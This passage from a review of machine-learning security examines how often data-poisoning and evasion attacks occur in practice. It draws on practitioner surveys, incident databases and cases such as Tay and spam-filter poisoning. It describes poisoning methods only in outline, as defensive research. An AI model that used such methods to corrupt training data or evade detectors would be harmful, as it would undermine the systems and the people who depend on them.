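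Interviews with 28 organisations, published in 2020, found that poisoning was the attack on machine learning they feared most. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, reports that both poisoning and evasion occur in practice. It also cites 15 interviews that found rudimentary attacks, and a study of 83 people that found low awareness of machine-learning security. Low awareness makes any count of attacks uncertain, because people who don't know what poisoning looks like may miss it or mistake an ordinary fault for it.

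*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) lists poisoning among the three attacks most commonly reported against deployed models. But its example, sending e-mails to subvert a spam filter, is the kind of attack that Nelson and colleagues carried out in an experiment. The paper better supports the narrower claim that poisoning matters most where a model is continuously updated with incoming data.

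*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) makes the strongest criticism of the research. Its questionnaire found that outsiders' access to training data is often restricted, and that studies of poisoning assume the attacker can alter an unrealistic share of the data. Cinà and colleagues also consider attacks that require control of the whole training set unrealistic. The criticism applies to some of the experiments in earlier sections more than others. Anyone can send a mailbox 101 messages, but few attackers could supply 15% of the requests to a busy website, and fewer still could build an accurate simulator of a chemical plant.

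Incident databases add some cases but can't show how often attacks happen. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, so it misses attacks that nobody noticed or reported. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes demonstrations by researchers as well as real incidents. In one of its cases, somebody uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service through which security companies share suspicious files. Some copies that no longer ran were still classified as ransomware. Nobody has established who uploaded them or why. The 2025 NIST taxonomy used for definitions in the first section classifies possible attacks but doesn't estimate how often they happen.

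The best-known example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to produce offensive statements in 2016. Cinà and colleagues cite it as poisoning in practice, along with a group of extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures to influence Google's image search. Both cases show that people will corrupt data when it is easy and the result is public. However, neither system was an anomaly detector, and some of Tay's worst messages came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed without learning from it. The false reports to Gmail are more relevant to anomaly detection, since spammers made them on a large scale to change what a filter accepted.

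Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that actual attackers use simple tactics, which is why security staff have not made defences against sophisticated attacks a priority. Simple tactics also take less effort. An intruder can steal an employee's password instead of spending weeks shifting a detector's centroid, and a fraudster can persuade a customer to make the payment. Evasion usually takes less effort than poisoning, but it is also constrained. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of evasion on data such as payments and medical records in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*. Like the Milan researchers, they stress that an altered record must still obey the rules of its domain. An attacker who wants to poison such data faces the same restrictions and must also wait for the defender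 to retrain.

Attackers who prefer simple methods can still contaminate the next model's training data without meaning to, as the unreported bank frauds show.
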